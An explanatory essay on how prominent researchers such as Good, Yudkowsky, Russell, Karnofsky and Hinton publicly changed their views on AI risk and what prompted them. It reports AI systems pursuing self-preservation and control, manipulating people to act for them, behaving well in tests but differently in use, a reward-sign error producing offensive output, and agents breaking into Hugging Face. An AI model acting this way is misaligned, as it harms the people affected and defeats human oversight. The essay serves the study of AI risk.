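# Public changes of view on AI risk by prominent researchers, and what prompted them

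## What counts as a change of view on AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, up to the extinction of humanity. Researchers have argued about it since the 1960s. In 2023 two of the most prominent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said publicly that they had come to take the danger much more seriously. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, but LeCun did not change his view in the same way. Other researchers had become more worried years earlier, and some have since become less worried.

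P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, gives values from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both written on AI safety for many years. These values are hard to compare because, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, many experts don't specify a time period, and "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The two publications also give different figures for Hinton, about 50% in one and 10–20% in the other, and a reader could not tell from them whether he had changed his mind or answered two different questions.

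### Four things that can change

A researcher's timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually the year by which the researcher gives it a 50% chance of doing so. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, but definitions differ, and the estimates depend heavily on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasts for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review, and people then checked it. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The median for the first question had been 2060 a year earlier,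 so it moved 13 years closer during a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The probability of disaster is a separate matter, and an estimate of it must specify both an outcome and a time period. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can still recover. They call it existential if humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to reach its potential. A researcher can raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm without changing their estimate for existential harm.

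People also change their minds about which harms they fear. Harm can come from misuse, where a person uses AI to build a weapon or attack a network. It can also come from misalignment, where an AI system doesn't pursue what its developers intend. The extreme case of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. Harm can also be systemic, as when many separate decisions to automate leave a few owners with most of the power without anyone having planned it.

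The last category is policy. Two people with the same forecast can want different laws because they have different values and things to lose. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently.

A researcher can change her timeline and policy views without changing her overall estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2020 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks that, if it does, the chance of human extinction by that year is 20%. Her overall risk estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Three years later, a new language model astonishes her, and she now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. The model also follows instructions better than she had thought possible, so she lowers the conditional risk to 12.5%. Her overall estimate is now 0.8 × 0.125, which is still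 10%, although the date by which she gives AGI even odds has moved forward by 55 years. She still fears loss of control, but she used to oppose regulation and now wants compulsory testing because there is less time to prepare. A newspaper could truthfully report that she had changed her mind, but readers would probably misunderstand which of her views had changed.

### Neural networks and surprises

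A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training software, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly feeds examples to the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Deep learning is the same method with many layers of units, so that later layers can build on patterns found by earlier ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a deep network with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.3 million images to sort pictures into 1,000 classes.

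A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Picking up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming helps it do this well across an enormous range of writing. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Developers choose the data and the training method, and they learn what the finished network can do largely by trying it. Its average prediction error falls fairly regularly as they add data and computing power, but it is much harder to predict which tasks a given improvement will make possible. Grey and Segerie describe a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best model would solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model solved 50.3%. The forecasters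 were too low again the following year, but Steinhardt had learned from the first surprise, and the new mathematics result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, close to the middle.

High test scores can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time on questions from a well-known knowledge test, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. Capability sceptics, who doubt that current methods lead to human-level intelligence, can fairly ask what a score measures.

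A mathematics score doesn't directly measure danger, but it can change a researcher's view of danger, most simply by making AGI seem closer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Their calm about the risk depends on that timeline, so evidence that AGI is much closer gives them reason to worry more. Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap, since a system that writes good software is some way towards writing software that breaks into computers. And a researcher who has badly misjudged what a network can do now has reason to doubt her judgement of what its successors will do.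 But a surprising result doesn't have to make a researcher more worried, since a model that grasps what people mean may look easier to align, as it did to the invented researcher.

The later cases refer repeatedly to a handful of events:

- September 2012: AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, wins the ImageNet contest in image recognition. Its error rate is 15.3%, more than ten percentage points better than the runner-up's.
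- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model. It scores about 43% on a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, on which human experts reach about 90%.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which has 100 million users within two months.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which scores 86.4% on the test of 57 subjects.
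- 2024: Reasoning models appear, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. In December OpenAI's o3 scores 87.5% on a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-4o, a model from earlier that year, had managed 5%.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes close to exhausting a standard yardstick. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put this model at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.
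- Summer 2026: AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with software tools, attack real organisations during tests. OpenAI (August 2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, attributed a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a swarm of its own agents.

### The argument for danger and the main reply

The case for worry is roughly as follows. Companies are building systems that may outdo people at most intellectual work. The builders cannot write down everything they want from such a system, so they train it on examples and hope the goal it learns also fits situations the examples didn't cover. Whatever its goal, a capable system will usually achieve it better by staying switched on and gathering resources, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Competition also rewards early release. If one company cuts its testing,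 its rivals lose ground unless they do the same, so they all end up testing less than they would like.

Grey and Segerie recount a small, real case of a model trained toward the wrong goal. While training GPT-2, OpenAI researchers accidentally changed a plus to a minus in the reward, the score that training is meant to raise. The model stayed fluent but learned to write text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

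Someone on the other side could use the same story to support their view, since people saw the fault when they looked at the output. On this view, engineers design, test and correct AI systems step by step, as they do with other machines, and no one has to get a superhuman system right at the first attempt. Sarma and colleagues describe a related position, that each improvement goes into use and shows its effects before the next large one arrives, which leaves time for safety measures and law to adapt. The drug industry offers some support. Drug companies compete hard but seldom do so by lowering safety standards, which Grey and Segerie attribute to compulsory trials, liability and the preferences of patients and doctors. They add that AI has few such checks.

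Much depends on whether the faults that matter will show up while people can still correct them. Offensive output from a text generator is obvious, but the faults of a system that behaves well in tests and differently in use would not be. If AI sped up AI research inside a laboratory, the time between versions could also become too short for outsiders to react.

Field surveyed people who work in AI and found that their answers clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Of the respondents, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups disagree less than a list of p(doom) figures suggests.

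He also found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. The correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and it could as easily run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about the risks. In addition, most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme. He then gave each participant a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and asked the same questions again. Opinions hardly changed, and he found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the warnings and the news article. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of an argument, but the result makes it less likely that experts are unworried merely because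 nobody has explained the danger to them.

### Reading a public statement

A change of view counts in the cases that follow only if there is an earlier statement, a later statement and the person's own reason for the difference, each with its date. Both statements must concern the same one of the four things above. If the later statement contradicts the earlier one, the change is a public reversal. A shift of any size in a stated probability or date after new evidence or argument is an update. Someone who said in 2015 that AGI was far off and in 2023 that governments should license AI companies has given opinions on two different subjects, so those statements don't show a reversal.

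The date matters most for the earlier statement. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, or as further away when they are telling a story of conversion, so an interview from the time is better evidence than a later account. The reason someone gives for changing their view is the best available clue to what prompted the change, but it calls for similar caution, because people do not always know what changed their minds and may offer the reason that is easiest to explain to a journalist.

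Private belief is even harder to establish. Speakers' employers, colleagues and investors can reward alarm as well as calm. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms with the largest investments in AI often make the boldest claims about how soon AGI will come, and that optimistic forecasts help to attract money and talent. A forecast may therefore be partly promotional. A warning may also serve a purpose, if the speaker hopes it will lead to a law that prevents the disaster. Stated probabilities can be unreliable too, because someone who has never worked one out may give a number when an interviewer insists, and then hear it quoted for years. The formal tests of whether people revise their probabilities sensibly assume that the stated figures reflect real beliefs, so all of these problems affect them.

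People's conduct is a partial check on whether they believe what they say about AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned a p(doom) of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies went on developing AI without slowing down. They may not believe their own figures, or they may sincerely hold them and still build the technology because they expect others to build it anyway, and with less care.

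## I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell and Holden Karnofsky: changes of mind before large language models

Long before computers could hold a conversation, a few people changed their minds about whether a superhuman computer would be good for humanity. They had little to fear from the machines of their day, so their cases help show whether argument alone can change the mind of someone who knows the subject. Field's experiment with short texts gave some reason to doubt that it can.

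### Good: "survival" becomes "extinction"

Irving John Good was a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In the 1960s he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers on recursive self-improvement nearly all start from it. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

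Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an intelligence explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In the 1965 paper he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the sentence usually omit that condition. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

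The later statement dates from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. After Good's death in 2009, his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, a documentary film-maker. In it Good recalls his sentence about survival, which he wrote during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He says that we cannot prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and that he thinks we are lemmings.

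Good's words are more cautious than the usual retelling. He presents his new view only as a suspicion and gives no probability, although he was a committed Bayesian. Read literally, the altered sentence means that humans will go extinct only if the machine is built, which is a weaker claim than that the machine will cause their extinction. The pessimism comes from his remark about competition, though a takeover by machines would not necessarily mean extinction either. The passage's closing line, about man building the deus ex machina in his own image, had already appeared in the 1965 paper.

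Good's reversal was also not public at the time. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Pendleton knew it existed, so the public learned of it when Barrat's book came out in 2013. Barrat gets some small facts wrong. He says Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, while *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) gives 9 December 1916 and Hut 8. Those errors don't affect the quotation, but its wording depends on Barrat's transcription.

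Good told Banks in December 1993 that his hopeful 1965 paper was provoked by a book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb and by the Perceptron, an early neural network that he had assessed for IBM. He finished a draft in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, when a machine cleverer than any statesman might have looked like a rescue. His reason for the gloomier view concerns the behaviour of nations. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in May 1997, and Good, a former county champion who had worked on chess programming, presumably noticed, but the passage Barrat prints doesn't mention it or any other machine. The passage is only a few sentences long, but it suggests that Good changed his mind about whether people would take the care he had been asking for since 1959.

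### Yudkowsky: does intelligence bring morality with it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's change is much better documented, largely because he wrote a series of posts in 2008 about how wrong he had been. In 1996, aged 17, he published an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, in which he argued that humanity's one responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any problems beyond that were not ours to solve. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute to bring such a mind about. (It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

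Yudkowsky's early confidence rested on a view about ethics. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says he believed in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what that was better than people could. He admitted that he didn't know what morality ultimately was, but this didn't trouble him because he expected the superintelligence to find out.

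He also argued that anyone who doubted life had a meaning to find should set that possibility aside. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, and it makes no difference what anyone builds. Only the cases in which life has meaning should affect the decision, and in those, he thought, the machine would do the right thing. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list message from September 1998 that is probably his, follows this reasoning to a grim conclusion. Its writer is willing to accept a painful death for himself and the entire human race, and says that the relative probabilities don't really matter.

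An expected-value calculation shows why they wouldn't. Let p be the probability that some things are truly worth doing and that every sufficiently intelligent mind will do them, and let G be the value of what follows. Let q be the probability that nothing is worth doing, in which case the value is zero. If those are the only possibilities, building the machine has an expected value of p × G + q × 0, which is positive however small p is, so it makes sense to build it soon.

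But there is a third possibility, that some things are worth doing and a very intelligent mind has no inclination to do them. Call the probability of this r and the resulting loss L. The expected value is then p × G − r × L, and if the loss is as large as the gain, building is a good bet only when p is greater than r.

Yudkowsky had overlooked this possibility because, as he says in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he had equated "right" with "universally compelling argument", meaning an argument that would move any mind that understood it. But a mind could know exactly why people object to being killed and still have no objection to killing them. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he calls the underlying error a "mysterious view of morality". Because he had never said what rightness consisted of, he could believe it had the power to make minds obey it.

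A second gap in the argument is that even a machine that wanted to find out what was right would need a procedure for doing so. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky asks where that procedure would have come from. He had imagined an AI that would write a better AI, which would write a better one, until one of them discovered morality. But if he couldn't write the procedure into the first program, he had no explanation for how it would get into the last.

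Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. On 14 September 2000, in a message headed *Re: Goals*, he told a mailing list he was now convinced that he needed to write a web page specifically about "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to be benevolent (Yudkowsky, 2000). The page grew into his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which describes the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he at first thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him reconsider his ethics without first having to admit defeat. He still doubted that a superintelligence that turned everything within reach into paperclips was possible.

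*My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how a science fiction story settled the matter for Yudkowsky. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection and treating them as opposites. The story, which he never finished, needed a third thing, a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. Comparing the three, he saw that each narrows the future to a small region of what is possible, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. That definition does not specify which region. A designer could give a machine any measure of a good outcome and the machine would steer towards it, so he could not infer its goals from its intelligence.

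He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He says he had missed this for six years, which puts the discovery in 2003, the same year given in LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. He warns that he isn't sure of the order of events or the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The message of 2000 and the book-length text of 2001 are firmer evidence, and they show that he was taking goal design seriously well before the moment he remembers as decisive.

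Of the four, Yudkowsky is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind through argument alone, rather than because a program did something surprising. This doesn't show whether his new view was right, since he had also reasoned his way to the old one and had been just as sure of it. The new argument shows only that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, not how likely a particular way of building one is to produce a bad goal. Evidence about real systems is relevant to that likelihood, and Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about it after 2021.

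### Joy and Russell: alarm inside the profession

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Joy feared robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Progress in molecular electronics added to his concern. He had expected computer chips to stop improving at their usual rate by about 2010, but this progress persuaded him that computers could be a million times as powerful by 2030.

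Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took longer to change his mind and had more influence on other researchers. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, whose first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By 2013, he writes, he was convinced that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In a talk at a London art gallery that November, he listed five candidates for the biggest event in the human future and chose the invention of superintelligent AI. The other candidates included an asteroid strike, a cure for ageing and a visit from superior aliens.

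Russell had left the question open in 1995, so this was an update rather than a reversal. He did reverse his opinion of his field's method. Researchers had always built machines to pursue an objective that someone else supplies, and judged them by how fully they achieved it. Russell came to think this was a foundational mistake, because a written objective is always incomplete and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that the problem is machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people really want, and he dismissed the Hollywood idea of a machine that spontaneously turns evil.

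Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. *Human Compatible* gives a numerical example of why the uncertainty helps. A robot is about to book a hotel room for its owner, Harriet. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it goes ahead, the expected value is the midpoint, +10. It could instead propose the booking and let her switch it off if she objects. There is a 40% chance that the value is negative, in which case she stops it and the result is zero, and a 60% chance that it is positive, with an average of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or +18, so the robot does better by letting her decide. A robot that was certain of the value would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that Harriet knows what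 is good for her and acts on it, which critics of the approach have questioned.

Natalie Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, reports that part of Russell's position came to him on the Paris metro, where he was learning a choral piece on his way to a rehearsal. It struck him that the quality of human experience was what mattered, and was therefore the purpose of AI. He didn't need to see a machine behave badly to reach this position, and the argument about objectives would have been as good in 1995, so something else must explain why he acted on it when he did. Progress in machines probably made an old question urgent for him, even if it didn't supply the answer. In April 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published a newspaper article on the subject that began with self-driving cars, voice assistants and a computer that had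 won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

The book also persuaded others. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, wrote in an endorsement printed in it that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Yoshua Bengio, who later changed his own research, called it essential reading. Pearl could have praised the book without calling himself a convert, so his words are some evidence that he changed his mind, even though endorsements are meant to sell books. A whole book by a respected colleague may persuade readers in a way that Field's short texts did not.

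### Karnofsky: what the silence of experts meant

Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about Yudkowsky's institute. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long post explaining why he wouldn't recommend it. He had three main objections to the institute's ideas and several complaints about the organisation itself.

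Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI built to maximise a supposedly "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, because any error in the theory could be fatal. His second was that the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which only gives advice. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work the same way. His third objection was that the institute's scenario needed many separate things to be true at once. Such scenarios are less likely than they seem. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance, all five hold only about 17% of the time.

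Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a route planner is safe because people know what they want from a route and can see whether they got it. But a tool that proposed a plan for curing a disease or running an economy would have to search through a huge number of plans and rank them by some criterion. If the criterion was wrong, the top-ranked plan might be disastrous, and the people reading it might not be able to tell. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, replied separately and conceded many of the complaints about its management.

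Four years later Karnofsky was directing the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) he put the importance of that risk first. The objections of 2012 had fared differently:

- He had no need to drop the first, about the danger of an AI with a "Friendly" goal. It counted against the institute's plan, and if anything it strengthened the case for worry.
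- He gave up the distinction between tools and agents as a reason to think that the experts had the matter in hand.
- The third, about the over-specific scenario, lost most of its force because he no longer relied on that scenario. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) he wrote of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and he counted misuse among the dangers as well as accidents.
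- He had also faulted the institute for avoiding feedback that would show whether its work was succeeding. By 2016 he thought that he had put too much weight on measurable feedback in general.

Karnofsky attributed the change to learning more about why so few experts seemed concerned about AI risk. This had puzzled him most when he first encountered the idea in 2007. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain, and the difference between tools and agents looked like one of them. Then he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and heard reports of a January 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no field had studied the question closely enough for experts' lack of concern to be evidence against the risk.

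The Bayes factor, a term Good introduced in 1958, is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the risk is serious. If experts have examined it, their silence might be four times as probable when the risk is not serious as when it is, so the odds fall to one to four, a probability of 20%. If nobody has examined it, silence is equally probable either way, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay even. Someone who thought experts had examined the risk and then learns that nobody had would therefore raise the probability from 20% to 50% without learning anything new about AI.

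Most of the evidence that changed Karnofsky's mind was about experts. The rapid progress in deep learning at the time also played some part, since he mentioned it in his 2016 writing. His opinion of the institute improved less than his opinion of its subject. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 that year but published strong reservations about its research along with the grant.

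## Geoffrey Hinton: the change of 2023 and his estimates since

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI risk after comparing computers with brains. He had spent about fifty years trying to find out how the brain learns, using artificial neural networks as models of it, and had helped develop the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. In the spring of 2023, aged 75, he began to warn that machines might soon be more intelligent than people, and that nobody knew how people would keep control of them.

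### What he said before

The best evidence of Hinton's earlier view is a conversation reported in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Nick Bostrom. Hinton, then at Google, had just given the keynote at a conference at the Royal Society in London. He told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

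The magazine's reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of how biology has wired her, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton's later accounts of his old timeline vary. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* also gives the earlier range. He told CBS, too, that he could no longer completely rule out five years, which he would have dismissed a few years earlier. That May he told the *New York Times*, in a remark that DW reprinted, that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50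 years or even longer away". The accounts may differ because one concerns general-purpose AI and the other concerns machines smarter than people.

### Danger or only timing?

Hinton clearly shortened his timeline, but it is less clear that he changed his mind about the danger. In 2015 he already expected governments to misuse AI and doubted that people could control something cleverer than themselves. He had little reason to treat either problem as urgent when he thought such machines were 55 years away.

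Hinton remembers his earlier attitude as more cheerful than his 2015 conversation suggests. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quotes him as saying that while he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". In the same interview, he says that his absence would have delayed the field by only a week or two, so he doesn't feel that guilty. He has also told The New Yorker that he came late to worrying about the risks. The 2015 conversation is better evidence of his earlier attitude, although people can be flippant at the end of a conference. Perhaps he knew the arguments and gave them little thought.

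The harm Hinton emphasised did change. When CBS asked him in March 2023 about AI wiping out humanity, he talked mostly about politics, having just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons immediately if he had them. In early May he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. Two days after that article appeared, he gave a talk at an *MIT Technology Review* conference that focused on loss of control.

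Brown sets out the steps of Hinton's argument in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The argument adds persuasion to instrumental convergence. Hinton expects that sooner or later someone will let AI systems set their own subgoals, because that makes them more useful, and that a clever system will soon choose control as one of them. It will also have learned to manipulate people by reading everything they have written about manipulation, so it can persuade them to act for it and won't need a body. By December 2025 Hinton was telling Zhao that he had wanted to warn about AI takeover when he left Google, but in his spring 2023 interviews he had also talked a good deal about misuse.

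Hinton also changed his mind about how far machines could go. He had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain and would improve as they became more like it. Someone who holds that view will expect progress to slow as machines approach the brain's abilities. Hamilton (2023), in *‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*, quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would be more intelligent than people. He now thought that they might already be learning in a better way than the brain does.

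### Why digital networks might learn better than brains

Hinton's argument came partly from his difficulties with a research project. In his last years at Google, he was looking for a neural network training method that a brain could plausibly use and that would run on hardware needing very little electricity.

The standard method for training neural networks is backpropagation, which Hinton helped popularize in 1986. The training software starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change to each connection would affect that error. It then adjusts all the connections at once. Testing one connection at a time would take a trillion trials for each adjustment of a network with a trillion connections. But backpropagation requires exact knowledge of the calculation that produced the answer, and researchers have no convincing evidence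 that the brain sends errors backwards in this way.

In December 2022 Hinton proposed an alternative to backpropagation in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* that has no backward step. Each layer receives real and false examples, and adjusts its own connections to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. The method worked on small problems, but it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several of them.

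Hinton ends the paper by explaining why such a method might still be useful. In an ordinary computer the software is separate from the hardware, so the same program runs identically on millions of machines. This takes a lot of power, because every transistor has to behave exactly as specified. Hinton suggested giving up that precision and letting a network learn to use the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model takes megawatts. What such a network learns is useful only on that piece of hardware and is lost when the hardware fails, so he called this "mortal computation".

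In the paper, the comparison is about saving electricity, but a few months later Hinton was using it as a warning. According to Brown, he told the May conference that people had worked out how to build immortal beings, because a digital network can run again on new hardware, but that the immortality was "not for us".

Hinton was most impressed that identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn. Suppose two copies have the same connection set to 0.50. One is trained on chemistry textbooks, and reducing its errors would require raising the connection by 0.04. The other is trained on court judgments, and reducing its errors would require lowering it by 0.02. The software averages the two changes and sets the connection to 0.51 in both copies. Because it does this for every connection, each copy learns from texts that only the other was trained on. Hinton told the BBC, in an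 interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

People can't share knowledge by copying the connection strengths in their brains, because no two brains are wired the same way. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics in sentences, and the student has to rebuild the knowledge from them. Hinton estimates that people share a few bytes a second this way, while copies of a network share gigabytes a second, about a billion times faster.

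Hinton's last step was to compare how much the brain and a neural network store per connection. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. He thought the systems behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion, yet he told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. If it has one-hundredth of the connections and only 100 times the knowledge, each connection holds 10,000 times as much as one in the brain. He said backpropagation might be a "much better learning algorithm" than ours.

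Hinton told the University of Toronto that his brain-like methods had worked in small networks but fell behind as the networks grew. He had assumed he hadn't yet found the right method. Then it occurred to him that digital systems might simply be better, and he says this is when he changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would come.

The abilities of language models had also impressed him. He has mentioned PaLM, a 2022 Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, which he regarded as a test of understanding. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, which Scanlan reprints with notes, describes a later test with ChatGPT. Hinton wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT's first answer was that he meant Fox News was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", its answer was that Fox News was addictive, like the drug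 OxyContin.

Hinton may have changed his view in more than one stage. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that during 2022 he stopped thinking of language systems as inferior to people. He has said that until the beginning of 2023 he still believed networks would improve by becoming more like brains.

### Objections to the comparison

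The connection counts for brains and language models are not directly comparable. The brain uses its connections to see, walk, recognise faces and do much else, so the number of facts a person can state is a poor measure of what their brain has learned. Brains and language models also learn in such different circumstances that a method that suits one might work badly for the other. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience and 100 trillion connections, or about 40,000 connections for every second. A language model has far fewer connections but learns from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Hinton offered his conclusion only as a possibility, and these figures are not evidence for a stronger claim.

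Other researchers had long pointed out that artificial networks need far more data and energy than people do. According to Hamilton, Hinton replied that this applies only to the initial training, and that once trained, GPT-4 can pick up a new task quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new experimental result faster than a schoolchild would. But a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its instructions usually does so without changing its connections, so this isn't the kind of learning that copies of a model pool. That pooling happens in training, and released copies don't normally learn from one another's conversations.

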